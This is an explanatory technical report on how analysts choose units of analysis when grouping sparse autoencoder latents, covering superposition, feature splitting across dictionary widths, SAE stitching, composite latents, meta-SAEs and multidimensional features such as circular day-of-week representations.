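# Choosing the Unit of Analysis When Grouping Sparse Autoencoder Features

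## What does a sparse autoencoder produce, and why must an analyst choose a unit?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret. It produces a list of learned directions, called latents, and a record of which latents are active on each piece of text. The list can have anywhere from under a thousand to tens of millions of entries. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its outputs. Researchers use latents to describe what a model represents, to look for signs of deception or dangerous knowledge, and to change a model's behaviour by raising or lowering their activations.

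For each of these uses, the analyst must choose a unit of analysis, which is whatever they label, count, test or intervene on as one thing. Training an SAE does not determine this choice. A single latent is often a poor unit, although it is the obvious candidate.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. A list of *n* numbers can be pictured as a point in *n*-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

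Looking for meaning in the individual numbers, the neurons, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated kinds of input, in this case academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual response is to suppose that meaning sits in directions, which need not line up with any one neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more properties of their input than they have dimensions, each as its own direction, which is called superposition. The networks were very simple, and the paper leaves open how much carries over to real ones. Once properties outnumber dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap and the properties interfere with one another. In an illustration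 from *Math for AI safety* (2026), five directions share a plane, with neighbours 72° apart. If two neighbouring properties are both present at strength 1, a measurement along the first gives 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference from the second. Such interference is tolerable as long as few properties are present at once. There is also far more room in high dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension.

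A threshold also helps separate properties that share a dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) analyzes the case of two properties stored in a single dimension. Any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each property's variance unexplained, but a readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, provided each is rare enough. An SAE uses a threshold in the same way.

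### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Training an SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into *m* numbers, where *m* is usually many times larger than *n*:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

Here *E* is a matrix of learned weights, *b* is a vector of learned offsets, and σ is a function that leaves most entries at zero and none below it. The simplest σ, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the *K* largest entries. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every entry that falls below a threshold learned separately for each latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

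x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + c

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent *i*, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and *c* is another offset. A latent consists of an encoder part, which sets how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is the sparsity penalty. *S* grows with the amount of activity, measured in some SAEs by the number of active latents and in others by their summed strength, and λ sets the price. (A TopK SAE can drop the penalty, because it fixes the number of active latents directly.)

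The sparsity penalty is a preference that the researcher builds into the tool, and some of the output reflects it. In an invented two-dimensional dictionary with decoder directions u = (1, 0), v = (0.8, 0.6) and w = (0.28, 0.96), the activation (1.6, 1.2) can be reconstructed exactly as either 2v or 1.25u + 1.25w. The first reconstruction uses one latent at total strength 2, and the second uses two latents at total strength 2.5, so either form of the penalty favours the first. It would do so even if the model stored this activation as two separate properties lying along u and w.

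The resulting dictionary has a width, *m*, which is the number of latents, and an L0, which is the average number of latents active on one token. Researchers set the two more or less independently. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models at widths from about 16,000 to a million, with target L0 values from 10 to 150. Google generally recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60 on the download page for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one part of that release. This is practical advice, and nobody has shown that Gemma 3 contains 64,000 distinct features or other units.

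An SAE's width can also overstate how many working latents it has. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 in the largest dictionary. About 65% of the latents in that dictionary never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working latents.

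### Cosine similarity

To group latents, an analyst needs some measure of how alike two of them are. The commonest is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results; the bottom line divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. For u and v above, the sum is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and since both have length 1 the cosine is 0.8, an angle of about 37°. Doubling the length of v changes nothing. For v and w the cosine is also 0.8, while for u and w it is only 0.28. (The 0.31 of interference in the pentagon is the cosine of 72°.)

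Suppose an analyst calls two latents related when their cosine exceeds 0.7. A latent u can then be related to v, and v to w, without u being related to w. Given these same three vectors, a rule that groups latents connected by a chain of related pairs puts all three in one group, while a rule that requires every pair to be related has to split them.

### Latents and features

Researchers often call the entries of an SAE's dictionary "features", as Templeton and colleagues do. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latents", to distinguish the learned directions from the conceptual features that supposedly make up the model's own representations. In this report, a "latent" is a direction the SAE learned, and a "feature" is a property the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not capture.

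A model can know a concept that no single latent in the dictionary represents. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The reconstruction may still capture the other boroughs, since several broader latents may together identify each one.

Conversely, a plausible-looking latent is weak evidence of a feature. Shi and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A more basic question is whether models are in any deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic, but they took the recurrence of similar latents across different models as a sign that the latents reflect something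 real.

### How a latent gets its label

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent a number and a direction but no name. The standard way to label a latent is to run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. Some versions add examples for contrast, such as the labelling prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which contains ten documents on which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and ten on which it does not.

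The label is therefore a guess from a sample, and the choice of sample can bias it. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) selected latents that had labels describing content and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then tested them on the same sentences in Serbian. The latents failed to fire on the Serbian sentences up to four times as often as on English rewordings. This figure is an upper bound because Karne selected the latents for firing on English and Russian. Serbian also has two scripts that convert into each other letter by letter, and the latents missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. The selection does not inflate this gap between scripts. The labels don't indicate either gap.

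Researchers score labels in several ways. In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts the latent's activity token by token. In detection, it judges whether a passage contains anything that fits the label, and in fuzzing, whether particular marked tokens fit it. But a high score can be reached without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 random latents from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Most of the positive examples had been cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models doing the scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, but a rule that only counted them, and depended less on the reconstruction, still reached 0.969.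 The labels do carry information. On passages cut at random, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 given the real labels and at 0.013 given shuffled ones. But a high score is weaker evidence for a label when it is reported without such a baseline.

### The candidate units

The default unit is a single latent, and sometimes it works very well. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

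A *cluster* is a group of latents that the analyst treats as one unit because their decoder directions are close or they are similar by some other measure. For instance, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The clusters depend on the similarity measure, the cutoff and the rule for joining latents.

The unit can be *a branch of a hierarchy*, which is a broad latent together with the more specific ones beneath it. An analyst can look for the hierarchy after training or build it into the autoencoder, as *Tree SAE* (2026) does.

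One possible unit is a subspace, since some features may need more than one direction. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mention an earlier finding that a cluster of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the days of the week as a cycle, which does not fit on a line. An ordinary SAE can use many latents to represent such a feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features that each occupy a subspace. The model assumes that these subspaces do not overlap, which is false in practice. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) changes the architecture so that a whole block of directions switches on or off together. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead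 sorts an ordinary SAE's decoder directions into subspaces after training, using group counts that the researchers chose, once 512 and once 768.

One possible unit is the set of latents active together, which Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) call a signature in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They compare texts by how far their signatures overlap. This comparison placed passages about political conferences near one another, which suggests that signatures carry meaning. However, signatures are not simple sums of parts. If they were, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". When Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to nouns, the change in the active set matched human judgements of conceptual change poorly.

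### How many latents concern chemistry?

Suppose a hypothetical SAE has eight latents with chemical labels: chemistry in general, acids, solvents, laboratory glassware, sodium, potassium, chlorine and bromine. If each latent is a unit, there are eight units. If a cosine similarity cutoff joins sodium to potassium, chlorine to bromine and acids to solvents, there are five. If the unit is a branch and the general chemistry latent heads a branch containing the other seven, there is one. If the four elements share a single subspace and the other latents stand alone, there are again five units, but the groups are different. If the unit is a set of latents active together, there are 255 possible non-empty sets, some fraction of which will appear in real text.

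A count such as "eight chemistry latents" depends partly on the model, and partly on the SAE's width, its training text and the unit the analyst chose to count. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had a latent, that rarely mentioned ones did not, and that larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. They estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with on the order of a billion working latents to have its own latent. A wider SAE may also divide a broad latent into several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

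An analyst would not have to choose a unit if a language model had canonical units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no variant versions), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). Whether language models have such a set is a separate question, but if one did, "how many units concern chemistry?" would have one answer, apart from disagreement about what counts as chemistry.

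## What happens to the latents when the dictionary grows?

When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, some of the extra latents split concepts that the narrower SAE already covered, and others capture concepts that it missed. Splitting raises a count such as "eight chemistry latents" without increasing how much chemistry the SAE covers. The basic observations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models that are small or long superseded. Work from 2026 changes how some of these observations should be interpreted.

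### Base64 and the first split latents

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of several widths on the activity of those neurons. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. At width 512, a single latent seemed to fire on all base64 text. At 4,096, three latents together covered that text, and at 16,384 many more did.

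One of the three latents fired preferentially on letters and another on digits. The digit latent also made a further digit less likely, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit is evidence that something else comes next. The third latent looked arbitrary until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded to a string that decodes to six spaces. It turned out to fire on base64 that encodes readable (ASCII) text. They had not been looking for that distinction, which was not visible at width 512.

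Splitting also explained some odd latents in narrow dictionaries, such as one that fired on every word-initial token "P". Representing only that would be a poor use of a layer's capacity, since simple statistics about which token follows which would work as well. In wider dictionaries, this latent split into many "P" latents, each of which fired in different contexts and made different next tokens more likely. The label "the token P" correctly described when the narrow latent fired, but it was misleading about what the model was doing.

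Bricken and colleagues found that latents merge as well as split as the dictionary grows, so a latent in a wider SAE can descend from two in a narrower one, and the links don't form a tree. They followed three latents for technical writing from width 512 upwards, linking two latents if the cosine similarity of their activations exceeded about 0.4 on the tokens where one of the pair fired. They chose this cutoff partly to keep the graph small enough to draw, so the exact number of links means little. The finer latents had more specific effects. One for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a finer one for machine learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

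However, a latent can split even where there is no real distinction. Shi and colleagues describe a constructed dataset on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, even though the underlying features have no finer structure. They also discuss a task in which GPT-2 small must work out which of two people receives something. In that case, a single two-valued property of position is spread over at least ten latents, which fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those latents have different functions.

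### Which concepts get a latent

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent at width 1 million split into two latents at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. They also found a group of earthquake latents at 4 million and 34 million, but none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

To measure coverage, *Scaling Monosemanticity* gave Claude a prompt naming a concept, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, had Claude describe each one, and asked a person whether any description singled out the concept. By this test, about 60% of London boroughs had a latent in the dictionary of 34 million latents. The test looks for a prominent, dedicated latent, so one that ranked sixth would count as missing.

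The link between frequency and coverage that Templeton and colleagues found for chemical elements also held for cities, animals and foods. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and the chance of a latent rose with frequency along an S-shaped curve. In all three dictionaries, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of working latents)

The two smaller dictionaries had roughly 1 million and 2.7 million working latents, and the largest had 12 million. So the largest SAE was 32 times as wide as the smallest but reached concepts only about 12 times as rare. An analyst who uses the stated width to predict coverage will overestimate coverage.

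The SAEs trained on a mixture very similar to Claude's own, so it is unclear whether the SAEs' training text or Claude's matters here. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, counts the SAE's data as a separate source of failure, because an SAE recovers a concept less reliably if its training activations rarely or never contain it. For example, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird photographs failed to learn a dedicated latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had.

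*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* gives a simple argument for why frequency matters so much. Suppose that every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, and that leaving one out adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs. A latent for that feature reduces this to λ, the penalty for one active latent. For a feature with frequency *p*, the latent lowers the average loss by *p*(1 − λ), so an SAE with *N* latents does best by covering the *N* most common features. Each extra latent then covers a new feature.

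That stops being true if some features are curves or surfaces. An SAE can cover a circle with a few latents, then lower its loss a little by adding more, each responsible for a shorter arc. If the circle is common enough, these small savings can beat the saving from a rare feature that has no latent at all. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α), and the loss on each feature falls as *n* to the power −β when *n* latents share it. When β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as

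N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

In one simulation with a single feature of this sort, 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. It is not yet known whether real SAEs waste latents this way. SAEs trained on artificial data stopped subdividing early when the data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle.

### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues devised SAE stitching to find out how much of a wider dictionary is new, which can't be seen from individual neighbourhoods such as those for San Francisco and earthquakes. They used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

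They begin by taking each latent *i* in the wider SAE and finding its closest match in the narrower one:

s(i) = max over j of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

If *s(i)* is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2), they call *i* a novel latent. If *s(i)* is above the threshold, they call *i* a reconstruction latent, because the narrower SAE already has a similar latent.

The next step is to check whether the names fit. Because an SAE's output is a sum, inserting a latent from another SAE only requires adding one term. If the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked, the reconstruction error should fall. If it duplicates something, the SAE adds the same content twice and the reconstruction overshoots.

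Bussmann and Leask gave the counts for the two narrowest GPT-2 SAEs in an earlier post. Of the 1,536 latents in the wider SAE, 657 were novel and 879 were reconstruction latents. When added to the narrower SAE one at a time, 628 of the novel latents lowered its error, while 598 of the reconstruction latents raised it. Adding all 657 novel latents together cut the narrower SAE's error by almost 10%. The wider SAE's error was about 18% lower than the narrower SAE's, so the novel latents closed roughly half the gap.

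One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest match in the narrower SAE concerns words such as "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent is active, the narrower SAE's error rises by 0.589, about twice the rise in the wider SAE. The narrower dictionary seems to lack this content rather than cover it with a broader latent.

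Reconstruction latents have to replace latents from the narrow SAE. To find the replacements, Leask and colleagues draw a graph with the narrow SAE's latents on one side and the wide SAE's on the other, and join any pair whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. In each connected group, they can swap the narrow latents for the wide ones. A swap almost always lowers L0, because the wide SAE represents the same content with fewer active latents. Most individual swaps raise the error, although the swapping stage as a whole lowered it on average. Leask and colleagues moved smoothly from a width of 768 to 12,288 through a series of hybrid SAEs by adding all the novel latents and then making all the swaps.

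The graph is not a tree, because some latents in the wide SAE connect to several in the narrow one. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern. Leask and colleagues suspect that these wide-SAE latents are combinations, such as a "blue square" latent where the narrow SAE had "blue" and "square".

The split between novel and reconstruction latents depends on an uncertain threshold, though little of the mismatch would appear without a change in width. Between GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents passed the 0.7 threshold, compared with 57% between SAEs of widths 1,536 and 768. Bussmann and Leask call 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and 281 of their 879 reconstruction latents lowered the error when added, as a novel latent should. For Gemma, the point at which added latents began to raise the error was closer to 0.4, so using the GPT-2 threshold would have labelled many redundant latents as novel.

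The method also assumes that latents with similar decoder directions function similarly. That was reasonable for the two narrowest GPT-2 SAEs, where decoder similarity and activation similarity agreed closely for pairs above 0.5. But *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two measures can disagree completely, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. It also analyzes a clean split, in which one latent splits into several that share its direction but fire in separate contexts. The decoder cosine between the parent and each child is then 1, while their activation similarity is the square root of the child's share of the parent's squared activation. With eleven equal children, the activation similarity is about 0.30, so a threshold of 0.7 would match every child to the parent by decoder direction but none by activation.

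### Larger dictionaries in 2026

Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, come closest to repeating that work on larger models. They trained SAEs at nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on two large embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one built on Llama. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, whereas the earlier studies used token-by-token activations, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next test.

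Peng and colleagues found that latents were much more stable than accounts of splitting suggest. About 70% of the decoder directions at width 4,096 had a match, at a cosine of 0.7 or more, in all five wider dictionaries. Matching latents by when they fired gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Common latents were more likely to persist. Leask and colleagues measured how much of the wide dictionary was new, while Peng and colleagues measured how much of the narrow one survived. The stability is compatible with the many novel latents in GPT-2 because a wide dictionary can keep most of the old latents and add a long tail of specific ones.

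Their theory predicts as much. It assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, much like the "true features" that Bricken and colleagues had conjectured. Under further conditions, including the right sparsity, a good SAE of width *m* recovers every feature whose frequency *p* satisfies

p ≥ C · T(m)

where *T(m)* is the combined frequency of all features rarer than the *m*-th most common, and *C* is a constant. As *m* grows, *T(m)* shrinks and rarer features qualify. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*-th feature falls as 1/*i*², quadrupling the width only doubles the number of features that the theorem promises, though simulated SAEs recovered far more.

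The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting should return as the dictionary grows further. For example, an SAE with one latent for the features pet, dog and cat learns a general pet latent. With two latents, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can represent pet, dog and cat separately. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for a latent in their Gemini SAEs that fires on inputs starting with "a". The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning on which the "a" latent fired.

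| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general latent in most of those cases. At width 131,072, the general latent worked again, although the specific latents were still there.

But the SAEs also differed in how many latents could be active per input, with 32 for the two narrower ones and 128 for the widest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the narrower SAEs too, the dip disappeared. At least some of the apparent effect of width therefore comes from forcing the SAE to be too sparse. The GPT-2 series used for stitching kept L0 between 35 and 44 while width grew 128-fold, so comparing its SAEs cannot separate the effect of width from that of excessive sparsity.

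Peng and colleagues explain the San Francisco latents in the same way. They argue that the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close together because each contains part of a shared San Francisco direction, which an SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would have learned separately. In their own SAEs, the median cosine among the latents chosen for "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. If they are right, some of the clusters analysts find among decoder directions would disappear under a different training setting. They did not test this on Claude.

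### Claims that depend on width

The number of latents depends on dictionary width, so a comparison such as "the model has more latents for San Francisco than for earthquakes" could reverse at another width. Percentages can mislead too. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested latents for specialised roles in attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens, and found lower pass rates in Llama 3.1 8B. It suggests that dictionary size may be the cause. If the dictionary grows but the number of specialised latents stays the same, their percentage falls. When a latent splits, each resulting latent can also have only a fraction of the score that the original would have had.

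Coverage scores have the opposite bias, since a wider dictionary has more latents that could match a concept by chance. In the bird study, the concept-matching scores of *untrained* SAEs rose steadily as width grew from 128 to 4,096. With that baseline subtracted, one SAE type scored best at width 512 and worse at larger widths.

The claim that a model lacks a concept is the least secure of all. A missing latent may mean that the concept's frequency is below about one divided by the number of working latents, or that the SAE's training text lacked the concept. Broader latents may also cover it jointly, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would cover New York City in Templeton and colleagues' example. Checking one wider SAE doesn't settle the matter, because the general "a" latent worked in the SAE with 512 latents, mostly failed at 2,048 and worked again at 131,072. Asking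 the model often gives better evidence, as when Claude was asked about the London boroughs.

Some conclusions do hold across widths. Karne broke down the failures of latents in Gemma 3 27B by language, script and rewording, mainly using SAEs with 16,384 latents, and the breakdown held when width and L0 changed. The breakdown described how latents behave in aggregate and did not depend on any particular latent existing.

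## Are the finest latents the model's basic parts?

When a wider SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones, researchers disagree about whether the specific latents, rather than the broad one, are the model's real components. Some think fine latents approach a fixed list of features that the model uses. Others think many fine latents are composites, which the SAE builds from simpler features because that makes its reconstructions sparser. A third group thinks some features have several dimensions, so an SAE has to cover each of them with many single directions. Eleven latents for San Francisco could therefore be eleven features, eleven combinations of a few features, or eleven directions within one feature.

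### The true-features conjecture

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a model has a definite set of "true features", more numerous and finer-grained than those their SAEs had found, and that a wide enough SAE might recover them. If so, a narrow dictionary is a coarse summary in which one latent stands for several neighbouring features, and sibling latents have similar decoder directions because the model stores similar features close together. The base64 latents fit this conjecture well, since the wider SAE exposed a real distinction that nobody had been looking for.

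It is hard to know when to stop splitting latents into finer ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies SAEs whose sparsity penalty is the summed strength of the latents, and shows that adding latents keeps lowering the loss through further splits until every direction in the data has its own latent. One latent pointing straight at an activation reconstructs it with less total strength than several latents combined, so an SAE with spare latents can lower its loss by giving the activation its own latent, whether or not the model treats it as a unit.

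Splitting latents more finely eventually reaches a limit, because activations that lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset can share a latent, and those very close to the offset need none. At that limit, the dictionary is a catalogue of the training data. Real SAEs are far narrower, so the limit doesn't describe any of them, but it does mean that finer latents are not automatically closer to the model's own parts.

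An SAE can use two latents to represent even a one-dimensional property. Dorrell discusses an earlier finding that SAEs for Gemma 2 learn pairs of latents with opposite decoder directions, which fire on 10 to 50% of the data. The pairs disappear if latents can take negative values. Dorrell argues that when a quantity is above its minimum more than half the time, the most efficient way to encode it is with two latents, one for each side of the median. An analyst who treated each latent as a feature would count two features where the model may have a single quantity.

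### Composite latents

Leask and colleagues illustrate the composite reading with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A narrow SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two of them fire on a blue square. A wider SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and only one fires on the same square. Both reconstruct the input perfectly. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though they contain no information that the six lack and none of them represents blue on its own.

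Suppose the six directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1. "Blue square" is then the sum of "blue" and "square", with length √2, or about 1.41. The narrow SAE reconstructs it with a total strength of 2, and the wide one with 1.41. "Blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share a component, while "blue square" and "red circle" are at right angles. So the composites form clusters of similar directions even though the underlying features are all at right angles. "Blue square" also has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", which would be just enough to link it to both in SAE stitching at the 0.7 threshold.

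An SAE needs 20 latents to represent ten colours and ten shapes separately, but 100 to give every combination its own composite latent. A narrow dictionary has too few latents for that, so composites tend to appear as the dictionary grows. To an analyst comparing widths, they look like a broad "blue" latent splitting into finer kinds of blue.

### Taking latents apart

If latents are composites, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, and used about four to reconstruct each direction. This was too few to give every direction its own meta-latent, so the meta-SAE had to learn components that many directions share.

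The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent decomposed into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

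Leask and colleagues then showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active on a given latent, and asked which of five latents they fitted best. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, so "sports" alone would usually be enough to pick out rugby. The right answer may also have leaked into the meta-latent descriptions, because the model that wrote them had seen descriptions of the latents each meta-latent was active on, including the correct one.

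The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. A larger or less sparse meta-SAE might find more shared components in the remainder, but some of it may be training noise, and some may be content specific to a single latent. For example, Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so a model presumably needs something beyond those three attributes to produce facts specific to Einstein. If the Einstein latent carries some of that content, it is partly a composite and partly a basic unit.

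The meta-latents closely matched the decoder directions of a narrow, ordinary GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many wide-SAE latents are combinations of narrow-SAE latents, but it isn't evidence that the narrow latents are indivisible, because the meta-latents depend on the width and sparsity chosen for the meta-SAE.

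Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent composites during training. The method trains an SAE and a meta-SAE in alternation, and penalises the SAE for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily. The penalty for a direction is

p = exp(−e²/σ²)

where *e* is the meta-SAE's error on that direction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty fades as the error grows. On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5%. The average fuzzing score for the latents' labels rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The SAE's reconstruction error went up by 9.3%.

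These gains are small, and a stronger penalty made the results worse. At the highest strength Levinson tried, the correlations rose by 2.6 to 3.8% and the reconstruction error by 13 to 20%. Levinson argues that some latents share a direction for good reason, and that forcing them apart damages the dictionary. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the label results went in the same direction, but the changes in correlation were mixed and the SAEs had not finished training.

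The examples also show that "basic" can mean different things. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained SAE had one for "too" meaning excessively and another for "too" meaning also. Levinson counts this as progress towards atomic latents, but the two new latents had lower fuzzing scores (0.681 and 0.174) than the original (0.727). These supposedly more basic latents are also more specific than the one they replaced, whereas the ingredients of Einstein are more general.

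### Features with several dimensions

Both readings so far assume that each feature is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features cannot be reduced to separate directions. They used SAEs to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such features automatically, and found that the days of the week and the months of the year are arranged in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found, use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Saturday.

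A circle lies in a plane, so two coordinates describe every point on it. But an SAE that uses one latent at a time can only approximate the circle. With seven evenly spaced latents, a point halfway between two neighbours has an error of about 43% of its length. Doubling the number of latents roughly halves the error, to 22% with 14 latents and 11% with 28. Each latent could get a sensible label, even though the model has only one feature.

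*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends this covering argument to more dimensions. Take a feature that varies in *d* dimensions at strength *t*, and suppose the SAE may use at most *k* latents at once to represent it. If *k* is smaller than *d*, and the feature fills at least a small patch of its subspace, then reaching an error of ε takes at least

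C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where *C* does not depend on ε. With one active latent, halving the error for a three-dimensional feature multiplies this minimum by four. Once *k* reaches *d*, the problem disappears, because *d* directions can reconstruct the feature exactly (if the SAE may use negative amounts of them).

A test of TopK SAEs on artificial data with features of known dimension shows how sharp the change can be. With 64 active latents, the SAE spread a 16-dimensional feature over about 32 latents. With 32 active latents, it spread the feature over about 647 and captured less than half of its variance. A four-dimensional feature used about eight latents in both cases.

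Even an SAE that can use enough active latents may fragment a feature if it is penalized on the summed strength of its active latents. An extra latent aimed between two directions of the same feature lowers this penalty, just as a "blue square" latent does, so the penalty doesn't distinguish a combination of two features from a position within one. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* looked for fragmented features in published SAEs by grouping their decoder directions into clusters of more than three and counting the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variance within each cluster. The median cluster had 1.67 latents per dimension for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2.

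The 80% cutoff and the usual step of subtracting the cluster's average push these ratios above 1 even when no direction is redundant, so a cluster of evenly spread, independent directions would score between 1.25 and 1.5. Composites also score high. The nine colour-and-shape latents vary in only four dimensions once the average is subtracted, which gives a ratio of 2.25. The GPT-2 figure therefore suggests that latents in a cluster share structure, but it isn't evidence for multidimensional features over composites.

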